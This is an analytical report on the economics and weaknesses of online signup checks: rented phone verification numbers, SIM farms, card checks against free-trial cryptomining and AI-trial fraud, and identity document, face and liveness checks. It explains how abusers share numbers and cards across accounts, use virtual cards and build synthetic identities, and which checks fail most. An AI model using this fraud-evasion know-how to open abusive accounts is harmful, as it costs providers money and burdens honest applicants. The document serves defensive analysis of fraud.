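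The same feature may explain why prices rise before elections. The researchers looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% (about 11 cents) on Telegram and 15% (about 15 cents) on WhatsApp. They found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook, where an account doesn't reveal the country of its number. The researchers infer that influence campaigns were buying local numbers, but prices would also rise if messaging apps tightened their checks before a vote.

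Some buyers have legitimate purposes. One of the four vendors whose prices the study used told Reuters that it operated legally and served testers, marketers and people who wanted to protect their personal data. The index can't separate these customers from abusers, so it is a better guide to the cost of passing a phone check than to the amount of fraud.

### Sharing one number among several accounts

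A service that allows several accounts per number lets an abuser spread the cost of the number across them. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this lowers the cost per account. If a SIM card costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then an account costs

K/m + c.

Maleki and colleagues took their prices from the 2014 Google study. A solved CAPTCHA costs 0.07 cents and an email account half a cent, so c = $0.0057. They set m at five because 58% of the abusive accounts in that study belonged to groups of five or more that shared a phone number. With a SIM card at $0.14, an account costs $0.14/5 + $0.0057, or about 3.4 cents. Buying a separate verification for each account, also at $0.14, would raise that to 14.6 cents, so a service that assumed one verification per account would overestimate an abuser's costs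 by a factor of 4.3.

Sharing a SIM card that costs $0.42, the highest price in the Google study, brings the cost to 9 cents per account. A single code still costs 14 cents, so the overestimate falls to a factor of 1.6. The cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for 8.5 cents at the time, less than the price of one code, so merchants must have shared numbers or found cheaper ones. Free internet numbers were one cheaper source.

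A cap on accounts per number limits this saving. At the higher SIM price, three separate codes cost $0.42, the same as one SIM card, so sharing a card saves money only from the fourth account, and a cap of three removes the saving. At the lower SIM price, sharing saves money from the second account, so only a cap of one removes it. The table compares the cap with other changes a defender might want, for an abuser who needs 60 accounts and can buy SIM cards at $0.42.

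| Change | Abuser pays for 60 accounts | Honest customer pays for one |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.38 | 14.6 cents |
| Codes cost 1 cent more | $5.38 | 15.6 cents |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | $5.50 | 14.6 cents |
| Other costs rise by 1 cent per account | $5.98 | 15.6 cents |
| Cap of four accounts per number | $6.64 | 14.6 cents |
| Cap of three accounts per number | $8.74 | 14.6 cents |

Raising the price of a single code doesn't affect this abuser, who buys SIM cards, so only the honest customer pays more. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the honest customer has to buy a code. Most honest customers already have a phone and pay at most the price of a text message. The model also leaves out the people a cap would hurt, such as relatives who share a number.

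A cap on accounts per number restores the price the check was supposed to impose but can't raise that price further. For Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts, a cap of one at the lower SIM price would have raised the bill from about $2,900 to $12,500. The right cap also depends on current prices. When Maleki and colleagues replaced the 2014 code price with the Cambridge averages, they found that removing the saving would require a cap of one account per number in the United States and between one and four in the United Kingdom. They kept the 2014 SIM prices, so these results are approximate. Google caps accounts per number but doesn't publish the limit.

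A cap at one service also leaves the number usable at every other service. Dek told the University of Cambridge that one SIM card "can be used for hundreds of different platforms". Vendors recover the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many smaller platforms. If a 42-cent card brings in 10 cents from each of 100 platforms, the vendor makes nearly $10 even if every platform enforces a cap of one. This may explain how a code can sell for less than a SIM card. It also means that the cost of SIM cards does little to protect a small service, because sales elsewhere have already covered it. Maleki and colleagues leave sharing across services out of their model.

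### Action against SIM farms and vendors

Vendors get many of their numbers from SIM farms, which run many SIM cards at once. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia, working with Europol and other countries' police forces, shut down a large one in an operation called SIMCARTEL. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and the seizure of 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that each hold many cards), 40,000 SIM cards and five servers. The network rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, and its customers used them to set up close to 50 million fake accounts. Investigators linked it to fraud that cost more than 3,000 victims in Austria and Latvia several million euros.

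Each card probably served many accounts. Fifty million accounts divided by 40,000 cards is 1,250 accounts per card. This is too high, since the network had probably discarded many cards over the years, and TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* mentions hundreds of thousands of further SIM cards. If the police seized 500,000 cards in all, there would still be about 100 accounts per card.

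According to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*, the network's websites also offered ordinary SIM card owners an income for receiving codes, much as some sites did in 2014. These numbers are harder to detect than those in a SIM farm because each belongs to a real carrier customer and has a normal history of use.

The effect of the raid on prices is unclear. The Cambridge team's published averages end in July 2025, more than two months before the raid, and Eurojust gives no prices. The effect may have been small, because vendors held millions of verifications for American and British numbers alone, according to the University of Cambridge, and replacing 40,000 SIM cards would cost about $17,000 at the highest price from 2014. The arrests and the loss of the equipment and websites may have mattered more than the loss of the cards.

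The effects of other enforcement are also uncertain. American authorities dismantled a SIM farm in New York in September 2025, according to CPO Magazine. Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge team plans to use the index to track its effects. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

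In late December 2025, one of the four vendors behind the Cambridge prices went offline without warning or refunds, according to the blog of a rival that stood to gain customers from the news. If that is accurate, prices before and after the autumn raids are harder to compare, because the index would have had to replace one of its sources at about the same time.

### Changes to the check itself

Services can also change the check without waiting for the police, for example by requiring applicants to send a text from the number they claim instead of receiving one. This would block numbers that can only receive messages, such as those on public gateways. SIM cards in a farm can also send texts, so vendors with physical cards could stay in business, probably at a higher price. Applicants would also have to pay for the message, which could be expensive for someone travelling abroad.

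Another option is to repeat the check a week after signup. An honest customer would need a few seconds to enter the second code, but many buyers of rented numbers would no longer be able to receive it. Vendors could rent numbers for longer, but that would tie up each SIM card and raise the price, which is the purpose of the check. The drawback is that the abuser would have a working account for the first week, which is long enough to use up a free trial of cloud computing.

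Neither change would do much to stop a person or an AI agent that needs only one account, since even a Japanese code costs $4.93 on average. If the account is later involved in a crime, investigators who trace the number will find the vendor's SIM card, or somebody who was paid to pass on a code.

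## Payment cards and abuse of free cloud trials

Many cloud providers ask for a payment card at signup, before the customer owes anything. The card gives the provider an account to bill when the free period ends, and banks normally identify their customers before issuing one. GitLab, which stores software projects and runs customers' code on its own machines, began requiring a card from new free users in May 2021, after people had used its free computing to mine cryptocurrency. GitLab (2021) called the requirement "imperfect" but expected each extra barrier to make abuse more difficult and expensive, and events in the following months supported both claims.

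### What a provider learns from a card

The provider sends the card details through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the number, the expiry date, whether the card has been reported lost or stolen, and whether enough money or credit is available. If it approves the request, it sets the amount aside until the provider collects or releases it. This step is called an authorisation. GitLab requested an authorisation for one dollar and never collected the money.

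The provider can also ask the bank to check the billing address and the security code printed on the card against the bank's records. Banks offer the address check in only a few countries, mainly the United States, Canada and Britain. A match shows that the applicant knows these details, but a thief may have stolen them along with the card number.

Many providers add a fraud score. Stripe's Radar rates each signup by network address, email domain and device fingerprint, according to Roberts. Lin and Wang add that it uses the card's history at other companies that use Stripe, such as whether an earlier trial on the same card led to a successful or failed payment. A bank's approval doesn't reveal that history.

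A cardholder who notices a charge they didn't make can ask the bank to reverse it, usually within about 120 days. The bank then takes the money back from the provider in a chargeback, which may come months after the charge, and the provider normally pays a fee as well.

A free trial opened with a stolen card often produces no chargeback. The one-dollar authorization disappears from the cardholder's account within days, and if the abuser leaves before billing starts, the cardholder has nothing to dispute. The provider never gets the report that would have confirmed the theft, so its records will undercount stolen cards.

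An approved card shows that the card worked on the day of signup, but not that the applicant owns it. Some banks also ask the cardholder to approve the transaction in a banking app, which European rules require for many online payments. This approval links the applicant to the owner, or at least to the owner's phone, but an owner can still run up a bill and not pay it.

### Prepaid and virtual cards

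A stolen card passes a one-dollar authorisation check because it is a real card with available funds. A prepaid card can pass because it needs to hold only one dollar. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* describes cards that pass the first authorisation but fail when billing begins after the trial.

One bank account can have many virtual card numbers, so a provider that allows one trial per card number may be relying on something an abuser can get for almost nothing. Honest people also use virtual cards, often to keep a forgotten trial from becoming a subscription. Sands told Every that she often sees ads for cards that expire after 24 hours and are meant for this purpose.

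Some AI companies responded to trial abuse by refusing all virtual cards, which Stripe says account for 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies. If honest applicants used virtual cards at the same rate, the hypothetical service with 980,000 honest applicants would turn away 147,000 of them. A check with a 1% false refusal rate would turn away 9,800.

### One card for many accounts

GitLab's card rule reduced mining for a few months, but by September 2021 the abuse was rising again. *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse by storing non-identifying credit card meta data*, a proposal by GitLab engineers, attributed the rise to some miners using the same card to validate many accounts. GitLab had no way to see which accounts shared a card. The card check had the same weakness as a phone check with no cap on accounts per number.

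GitLab's engineers proposed storing each card's last four digits, type and time of validation, which would take one engineer about a month to build. A member of the security team hoped that one bad card would then reveal every account linked to it. The method would also have produced false matches, because four digits allow only 10,000 combinations. Among 100,000 cards, about ten would share each combination, or somewhat fewer once GitLab separated Visa from Mastercard. A match is a good reason to look at an account more closely, but automatically blocking every matching account would also block honest customers.

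GitLab now refuses any card linked to a user it has banned, according to GitLab's *Identity verification*. It no longer asks every new free user for a card. Everyone confirms an email address, medium-risk applicants also confirm a phone number, and only high-risk applicants must provide a card.

The size of the first improvement is unknown because neither GitLab document gives a count of abusive accounts. Mining also becomes more or less attractive as cryptocurrency prices change, so abuse may fall after a new check for reasons unrelated to the check.

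### PurpleUrchin

Cryptocurrency mining means running calculations that help maintain a digital currency in return for new coins. Coins mined on ordinary cloud machines are worth far less than the computing costs, so mining there makes sense only if somebody else pays. Security researchers call mining on free trials freejacking.

In October 2022, Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, described one such campaign, which her employer, the security company Sysdig, named PurpleUrchin. She reported more than 30 accounts at GitHub (a code-hosting service), 2,000 at Heroku (a cloud platform) and 900 at Buddy (a service for building software). Three months later, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed more than 130,000 accounts to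 a South African group that it calls Automated Libra, with 100,723 of them at Heroku. It traced the group's activity back to August 2019.

Growth explains part of the difference. The group created three GitHub accounts in September 2022, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November, according to The Hacker News (2023), so most of the GitHub accounts appeared after Morin's report. The group's software created three to five accounts a minute at its peak. At that speed, November's total would take three to five days, so the software ran intermittently or Unit 42 saw only some of its output. Unit 42 calls its count an estimate based on limited visibility.

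GitHub gave free users 2,000 minutes of computing a month, and Morin estimated that each abusive account cost GitHub $15 a month. To earn $137, the group would have needed about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing. At $15 per account, that is about 6,900 accounts, which would have earned about two cents each.

Morin valued the computing at the price a customer would have paid, so GitHub's actual cost was probably lower. She also based the estimate on Monero, which is better known than the coins the group was mining. But GitHub's loss exceeded the group's gain by so much that neither correction would close the gap. She suggests the operation may have been a rehearsal for mining more valuable coins, or a cover for something else.

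Each account earned two cents, so a small increase in cost would have removed the profit. The GitHub signup that Unit 42 observed involved a CAPTCHA and an emailed code, which together cost the group almost nothing. A phone code would have cost about 8 cents at the cheapest recent prices, four times what an account earned.

The group also used paid services and left the bills unpaid, a practice that Unit 42 calls "Play and Run". Unit 42 has high confidence that some of the accounts used fake profiles and card details. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, though it suspects that others were much larger. That is more than the $137 in Morin's example, but it is the provider's loss, and the group would have mined cryptocurrency worth only a fraction of it.

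### How providers responded

In August 2022, two months before Morin's report, Heroku had already announced that it would end its free plans on 28 November, saying its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. The cheapest computing plan afterwards cost $7 a month. A miner who actually paid $7 for an account that earned a few cents would lose money, but students who had been running small projects for free would also have to pay. Heroku promised a separate programme for students and non-profit groups.

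The group's GitHub accounts multiplied in the weeks before Heroku ended its free plans. That timing fits displacement, in which refused applicants move to a service with weaker checks. Unit 42 thinks the group probably chose GitHub because accounts were easier to create there. The evidence for displacement is thin, though, because the group had worked across several platforms for years.

GitLab kept offering free computing but limited how much each account could use. From July 2021, it applied a monthly quota to public projects in new accounts. Public projects had previously been exempt. In January 2022, it also dropped the card requirement for users whose projects ran on prepaid computing time, because prepayment made the check unnecessary.

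### Stolen AI access is worth more

Mining destroys nearly all the value of the computing it uses. A thief who signs up for an AI company's trial can keep much more of that value by reselling the access. Sands told Every about a large AI company that spent $25 on computing for each free trial. Only 4% of the trials led to a paid subscription, so the company spent $625 on trials for every paying customer. If a thief resold $25 of access for a tenth of its value, the account would bring in $2.50, which is 125 times the two cents from mining and easily covers a phone code and a solved CAPTCHA.

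Roberts reports that one Stripe client raised its conversion rate from one trial in 25 to one in three by blocking fraudulent accounts. If the client kept all its paying customers, it must have blocked 88 of every 100 applicants. At $25 a trial, its cost per paying customer would have fallen from $625 to $75. The conversion rate doesn't show how many of those 88 were honest people who would have tried the product and left, because refusing them also raises the rate.

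Lin and Wang write that Stripe's Radar blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and prevented an estimated $4.4 million in losses, or about $8 per trial. They also write that it predicts trial abuse "with 90% accuracy", but they don't define accuracy. If they mean that 90% of the trials it blocked were abusive, then about 55,000 of the 550,000 were not. If they mean that 90% of all its decisions were correct, the figure is less impressive, because accepting every signup would be correct 83% of the time where one signup in six is fraudulent.

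The one-in-six figure counts attempts, according to Subscription Insider. An abuser who is refused ten times is counted ten times, so abusers should make up a smaller share of accepted customers. Sands told Every that a narrower group, people who repeatedly open accounts to collect new-user credits, accounts for about 7% of signups.

### Why the bill comes too late

A cloud provider can't take back computing that a customer has already used, whereas a shop can keep its goods if it discovers a stolen card before shipping them. Sands told Roberts that thieves use software agents to spend a trial's allowance within minutes, which leaves no time for an employee to investigate. The sums can be much larger with monthly billing. Sands told Every that some customers use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing in a month, a day or even an hour, and that the loss has already happened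 by the time a payment fails.

Providers can reduce the loss by charging earlier, limiting use, or both. Suppose an abuser with a stolen card uses $50 of computing an hour without a break, and the card's owner takes ten days to notice the first charge and cancel the card. The table gives the most the provider could lose, excluding chargeback fees.

| How the provider charges | Loss if the card can't cover the bill | Loss if the card is stolen but has money behind it |
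|---|---|---|
| One bill after 30 days | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| A charge whenever the customer owes $100 | $100 | $12,000 |
| Payment in advance, $100 at a time | nothing | $12,000 |
| Payment in advance, with a $100 limit in the first month | nothing | $100 |

Payment in advance protects the provider from empty cards, because the bank has to approve the full amount before the customer can use anything. It helps less with stolen cards, because the owner can still reverse every payment. A bank would probably stop a card before its 120th charge of $100 in ten days, so the loss would probably stay below $12,000. Only the limit protects the provider against both kinds of card, but it also delays honest customers who need a lot of computing on their first day.

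How well a low limit works also depends on how carefully the provider raises it. In August 2025 a federal court in Brooklyn sentenced Charles O. Parks III to a year and a day in prison for obtaining more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 and using it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, he registered many accounts under various names and companies, then persuaded the providers to grant him higher levels of service. He told one of them that he was building a training company for 10,000 students. He also deflected the providers' questions about his unpaid balances.

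Parks made up to 29 cents for each dollar of computing he took, compared with about an eighth of a cent in Morin's estimate for GitHub. A signup check meant to make thousands of tiny accounts unprofitable would have cost him very little. The providers lost the most money when they extended credit to accounts that had already passed signup.

### People without a suitable card

In 2021 GitLab offered alternatives to people who couldn't or wouldn't provide a card. They could run their code on their own machines, install GitLab's software themselves, or use only the features that needed no computing from GitLab, and trial users could contact the sales team. The first two options require equipment and skill that a beginner may not have.

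In the forum discussion *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, one person wrote that they were teaching programming to people in economically unstable countries and had recommended GitLab as a place to practise. Another user's account remained unvalidated after they entered their card details and waited. The discussion doesn't show how common these cases were. In *Instance Resiliency*, GitLab acknowledges that its measures against mining affect free and trial users.

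Card checks burden honest applicants more when they replace another check. GitLab lists 36 countries and territories where phone verification is unavailable or unreliable, and advises people there to try a credit card or contact support. The 15 with no phone verification include Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia, where most adults have no credit card. They also include Russia, where cards from local banks haven't worked with foreign merchants since Visa and Mastercard left in 2022. Honest applicants in these places may therefore fail both checks.

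### When the payer is software

A bank checks a card number the same way whether a person or an AI agent enters it, so the card check is equally reliable in both cases. Customers can give an agent a virtual card with a low limit to protect themselves from its mistakes, but to the provider this card looks like the virtual cards that abusers use.

Payment companies are now building payment tokens for agents. With Stripe's shared payment token, which Sands described to Every, an agent gives the seller a token instead of the buyer's card details. Stripe's fraud scores come with the token, even if another company processes the payment. Visa and Mastercard announced their own tokens for agents in 2025. Such a token still depends on a card that a bank issued to a person or a company. A provider that accepts the token may not know who that is, but the bank usually does, and a court can order the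 bank to disclose it.

Any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank, because a wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money. Roberts describes two systems, Tempo, which Stripe backs, and x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, that would let customers pay for AI services as they use them with stablecoins (digital coins whose value follows a currency such as the dollar). Customers would not build up unpaid bills, and no card issuer could reverse their payments, so the provider's loss in both columns of the table would be close to zero.

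Such a payment also gives the provider no name. An agent with a funded wallet could pay for a cloud account without any person's card, and the provider would know only that the wallet held enough money for the next few minutes of computing. Investigators could follow the payments on the blockchain, the shared record of transactions, and might reach an exchange that knows who its customers are. Parks moved his coins through exchanges, an online payment provider and a marketplace for digital collectibles before the money reached him, and prosecutors still set out the route in court. He had also registered accounts with email addresses from his own companies, a mistake that a more careful thief would have avoided.

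## Identity documents, face checks and synthetic identities

Applicants can pay for a cloud account from a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name, but a document check requires a name and evidence of it. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card and takes a selfie, and a specialist vendor's software accepts or rejects them. Banks use these checks to open accounts online, and the checks spread through US benefit programmes during the pandemic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025).

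Document checks cost abusers much more than phone codes do. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that forged images of identity documents were on sale for $15 each, nearly 60 times the average price of an American phone code. At that price, Stripe's user with 86,000 accounts would have paid about $1.3 million for one image per account, and more if some images failed.

### What each step assumes

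The check starts when the vendor's app or web page photographs the document and the applicant's face, though some vendors also accept an existing file. This step assumes that the picture shows something that was in front of the camera a moment ago. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) uses the term "document liveness" for the presence of the physical original.

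Software then looks for signs of forgery. The FIDO Alliance distinguishes counterfeits, made from scratch by someone other than the issuer, from tampering, in which someone alters a genuine document. The software may compare the layout with a template, look for traces of editing, and check that the printed details match those in the barcode. These checks depend on a phone picture showing the difference between a real document and a fake. Arun Vemury, who directs the biometrics centre at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Nextgov/FCW that physical licences don't necessarily have security features designed for online checks. An inspector can tilt a card to see its hologram or feel its raised print, which a vendor can't do with a picture.

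Some vendors also compare the name, date of birth and document number with records held by the issuer or by a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports on how people repay their debts. The comparison is reliable only if the record is right and a stranger would not know what is in it. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, urges federal agencies to stop assuming that strangers don't know this information, because data breaches have exposed the personal details of millions of Americans.

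Face matching compares the selfie with the photo on the document, and relies on that photo showing the person named on it. The liveness check relies on the vendor receiving the image the camera took, unaltered. Active liveness checks require the applicant to blink or turn their head, for example, while passive ones analyse an ordinary selfie.

### Recognising a forged document

DHS has run two rounds of independent tests. In the first, it gave 12 document-checking systems 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Results varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that photographed it. DHS didn't publish the error rates, which Vemury described to Nextgov/FCW as "quite large". He said the details might help criminals. The department recommended choosing systems with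 error rates below 10%, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted that limit in its identity guidelines.

DHS released more detail from the second round, its 2025 rally, for which its forensic laboratory helped supply the fakes. Only one of the seven document systems met the department's minimum standards for both kinds of error and for system failures, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Vendors took part under code names, but Microblink claims to be the only one that met every standard, so the best system was probably Microblink's. The table applies the published rates to the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 signups, 2% of them fraudulent, assuming every fraudster submits a forgery like those in the test.

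| System | False acceptance | False refusal | Fraudsters let through, of 20,000 | Honest applicants refused, of 980,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink (its own figures) | 0.88% | 3.15% | 176 | 30,870 |
| System 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 2,760 | 5,880 |
| System 4 | over 10% | over 97% | over 2,000 | over 950,000 |

System 4 accepted forgeries more than three times as often as genuine documents, so a pass from it should make a provider more suspicious of the applicant. Even with the best system, about 61% of the people refused would be honest. A provider that used it would need staff to review refusals, or another way for honest applicants to prove who they are.

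The description of Microblink's webinar *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) gives the sample as more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, whereas Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Both describe a test of American documents. A cloud provider with customers in 100 countries would also need to recognise genuine identity cards from all of them, which neither round measured.

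### Matching faces

Face matching is the most reliable step. In its first round of tests, DHS tried 16 systems on 1,633 volunteers. The target was to accept no more than one random stranger in 10,000. Nine systems wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine pairs, but the worst matched nobody to their own document. Errors in reading the face from the document made up 55% of the total. Impostors who resembled their target in characteristics such as age and sex succeeded ten times as often as random ones, and a thief would have reason to choose such a victim.

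DHS repeated the test in 2025 with 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met its minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. DHS thinks decades of government testing and feedback may explain why face matching works better than the other steps, according to a post reprinted in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*.

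A provider could also compare each new selfie with those of its existing customers, to catch people who open many accounts. This works less well as the provider grows. At one false match per 10,000 comparisons, a new applicant at a service with 100,000 customers would match about ten strangers. A stricter match threshold would reduce false matches but also miss more repeat applicants.

### Checking that the face is live

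*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reported NIST's first evaluation of software that detects fake faces, covering 82 passive algorithms. One vendor's algorithm made almost no errors on printed photos and pictures shown on a screen, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Only three algorithms could detect them while rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* notes that combining several algorithms improved the results.

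DHS used volunteers and phones rather than stored images. Its first liveness test covered six active and 15 passive systems, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system misclassified 88% of the printed and on-screen fakes, although the median error rate was 2%. The median passive system accepted all the genuine users, while the median active system accepted 85%. Active systems refused 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

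Passive systems had weaker results in 2025. Eight of the 12 met DHS's limit for false refusals, but only one met its limit for false acceptances, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, in 2.3 seconds. An active system stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users. These results suggest that most vendors of passive systems had tuned them to avoid refusing genuine users. They don't show that the products had got worse since the first round, because DHS may have used harder attacks.

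*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much false refusals depend on the conditions. The researchers, working with DHS, photographed 634 volunteers on three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to refuse about 1% of genuine users. The table gives the false refusal rates. A system passed if it refused fewer than 3% on every phone.

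| How the volunteer took the selfie | Systems that passed, of 9 | Average false refusal | Median false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding | 7 | 4% | 0% |
| Alone, following an app's instructions | 4 | 8% | 2% |
| Near darkness, with staff guiding | 1 | 14% | 4% |

One system refused nobody in office lighting, but in near darkness it refused 66% of people photographed on an iPhone and 4% of those photographed on a Samsung phone. A vendor's advertised error rate may therefore be accurate for its own laboratory but far too low for applicants at home in the evening. The study didn't test attacks, so a system that passed may simply have been lenient.

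### The whole check

Honest applicants have to pass every step, so each added step can wrongly reject more of them. If the document, face and liveness steps each accept 95% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent, together they accept about 86%. For the three together to accept 90%, each would have to accept about 96.5%. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that DHS combined the results for its three kinds of technology in more than 3,000 ways, and that only 5% of the combinations let genuine users through at least 90% of the time.

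Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured the whole check directly in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. The US General Services Administration, which runs the government's login service, recruited 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used their own phone to photograph their own document and face for five vendors, in random order. The researchers tested whether any demographic group's refusal rate differed from the vendor's average by more than chance would explain.

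| Vendor's code name | False refusal | Margin for chance, in points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | none |

None of the five accepted 90% of its genuine users, which fits the poor results from DHS's combinations. The best of the five would reject about 103,000 of the hypothetical service's 980,000 honest applicants.

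The demographic results compare each vendor's groups with that vendor's own average, so Hedgehog drew no criticism on this measure even though it rejected more than half of the participants in nearly every group. The margins of error are also wide, partly because the darkest skin group had only 576 participants, so the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

The refusal rates may be too low, because the researchers left out people who gave up partway through. The rates may also overstate software error, since some participants may have photographed an expired licence. The researchers hadn't yet separated the causes of refusal. They slipped in known fraudulent attempts to make sure that no vendor was simply accepting everybody, but kept these out of the figures and published no results for fraud.

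Vendors don't always know how well their products work. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that vendors often rely on customers to tell them how much fraud gets through and how many real people their products block. He added that when a system rejects a real person, it is easy to assume it caught a fraudster.

### Synthetic, stolen and borrowed identities

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details and belongs to no actual person. In the United States, it often pairs a real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth. A stolen identity belongs to a real person who doesn't know it is being used. A borrowed identity belongs to a real person who lends or sells it. The table shows which steps should stop each kind in the simplest case.

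| Identity | Test for forgery | Comparison with issuer records | Face match | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, on a forged document with the applicant's own photo | should refuse | should refuse | passes | passes |
| Stolen, with the victim's genuine document | passes | passes | should refuse | passes |
| Borrowed, with the owner taking part | passes | passes | passes | passes |

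Face matching and liveness checks do not detect a synthetic identity if the applicant puts their own photo on the document. The provider then has to recognise the forgery, which is the step DHS found least reliable, or check the applicant's details against records.

Credit bureau records are a poor defence because they can come to include the invented person. When someone applies for a loan under a name and number the bureau doesn't recognise, the lender's enquiry can be enough to start a new file. The first lender will probably refuse, but eventually one grants a small amount of credit. The fraudster repays it on time for months or years, building a history that looks like any careful borrower's, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Until then, the bureau will confirm that the person exists and pays their bills. If a bank has issued a genuine card in that name, a cloud provider's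 card check will pass too.

Victims of ordinary identity theft complain when they get a bill they don't recognize. A synthetic identity has an invented name, so no real person gets the bill. The Social Security number may belong to a child, who won't apply for credit for years and may not discover the misuse until then. The lender sees a customer who stopped paying, and usually records a bad debt rather than a fraud. Card fraud on free trials goes uncounted for a similar reason.

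Estimates of losses from synthetic identities vary widely. The consulting firm Auriemma put the cost to American lenders at $6 billion in 2016. FiVerity, which sells fraud detection, estimated $20 billion for 2020. In 2024 the credit bureau TransUnion reported that lenders had about $3.2 billion at risk in accounts it suspected were synthetic, a measure of potential rather than actual losses. Losses may have tripled between 2016 and 2020, but the two estimates more likely differ because the firms used different methods. All three firms sell services to lenders, and each had to guess which defaulters had never existed. Government figures don't resolve the differences. GAO told Nextgov/FCW that it isn't currently feasible to estimate how much of the government's improper payments involves identity problems, because agencies can't record identity as a root cause.

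Checking identity details with the issuer works better than checking them with a credit bureau. Since 2020 the US Social Security Administration has let financial institutions check, with the customer's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth match its records. An invented name paired with a child's number fails this check, however good its credit history. The service doesn't help with stolen or borrowed identities, because all their details match, and some honest people will fail because they changed their name without telling the government. Most cloud providers can't use it because it is limited to the financial industry. Fatima and colleagues similarly expect vendors to do better when they can check a licence against the records of the state that issued it, but not every state offers this.

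### Documents and faces made with AI

In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI. Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, including altered or wholly generated identity documents used to open accounts. FinCEN gave no count, but it asked banks to include a standard phrase in these reports, which should make them easier to count. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned in 2022 that manipulated face images could help criminals commit document fraud. These alerts show that people are attempting this kind of fraud but not how often they succeed, because banks can't report forgeries they don't notice.

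Tests of detection software don't yet fill the gap. Fake identity cards remained difficult to detect in a 2025 academic competition, according to Biometric Update. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers measure two threats separately: physical fakes held up to a camera, and images digitally altered or substituted for the camera's own. No common framework covers both. DHS's published liveness results concern physical fakes, so a vendor that did well in those tests may still do badly against a software-generated face.

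### A test of 15 age-check operators

The broadest recent test of checks in actual use looked at age checks on adult websites. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, June 2026) examined how 154 popular sites in Britain, France, Germany and Italy establish that visitors are over 18. Most of the sites in the three EU countries had no check, although the law required one. The rest mainly relied on 15 specialist operators, which the researchers tested by hand.

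| Route | Operators offering it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating age from a selfie | 10 | all ten approved at least one face that wasn't a live applicant's |
| Picture of an identity document | 8 | four accepted an obvious fake |
| Payment card | 5 | all ran a real transaction, so an invented card number failed |
| Email address | 3 | all refused disposable addresses, and the researchers' own ordinary ones |
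| SMS code | 1 | accepted a temporary number, and accepted it again within minutes |
| State digital identity | 0 | nothing to test |

These counts come from the paper's text, but its summary of each operator's methods lists only two for email and four for cards, plus some websites' in-house card checks.

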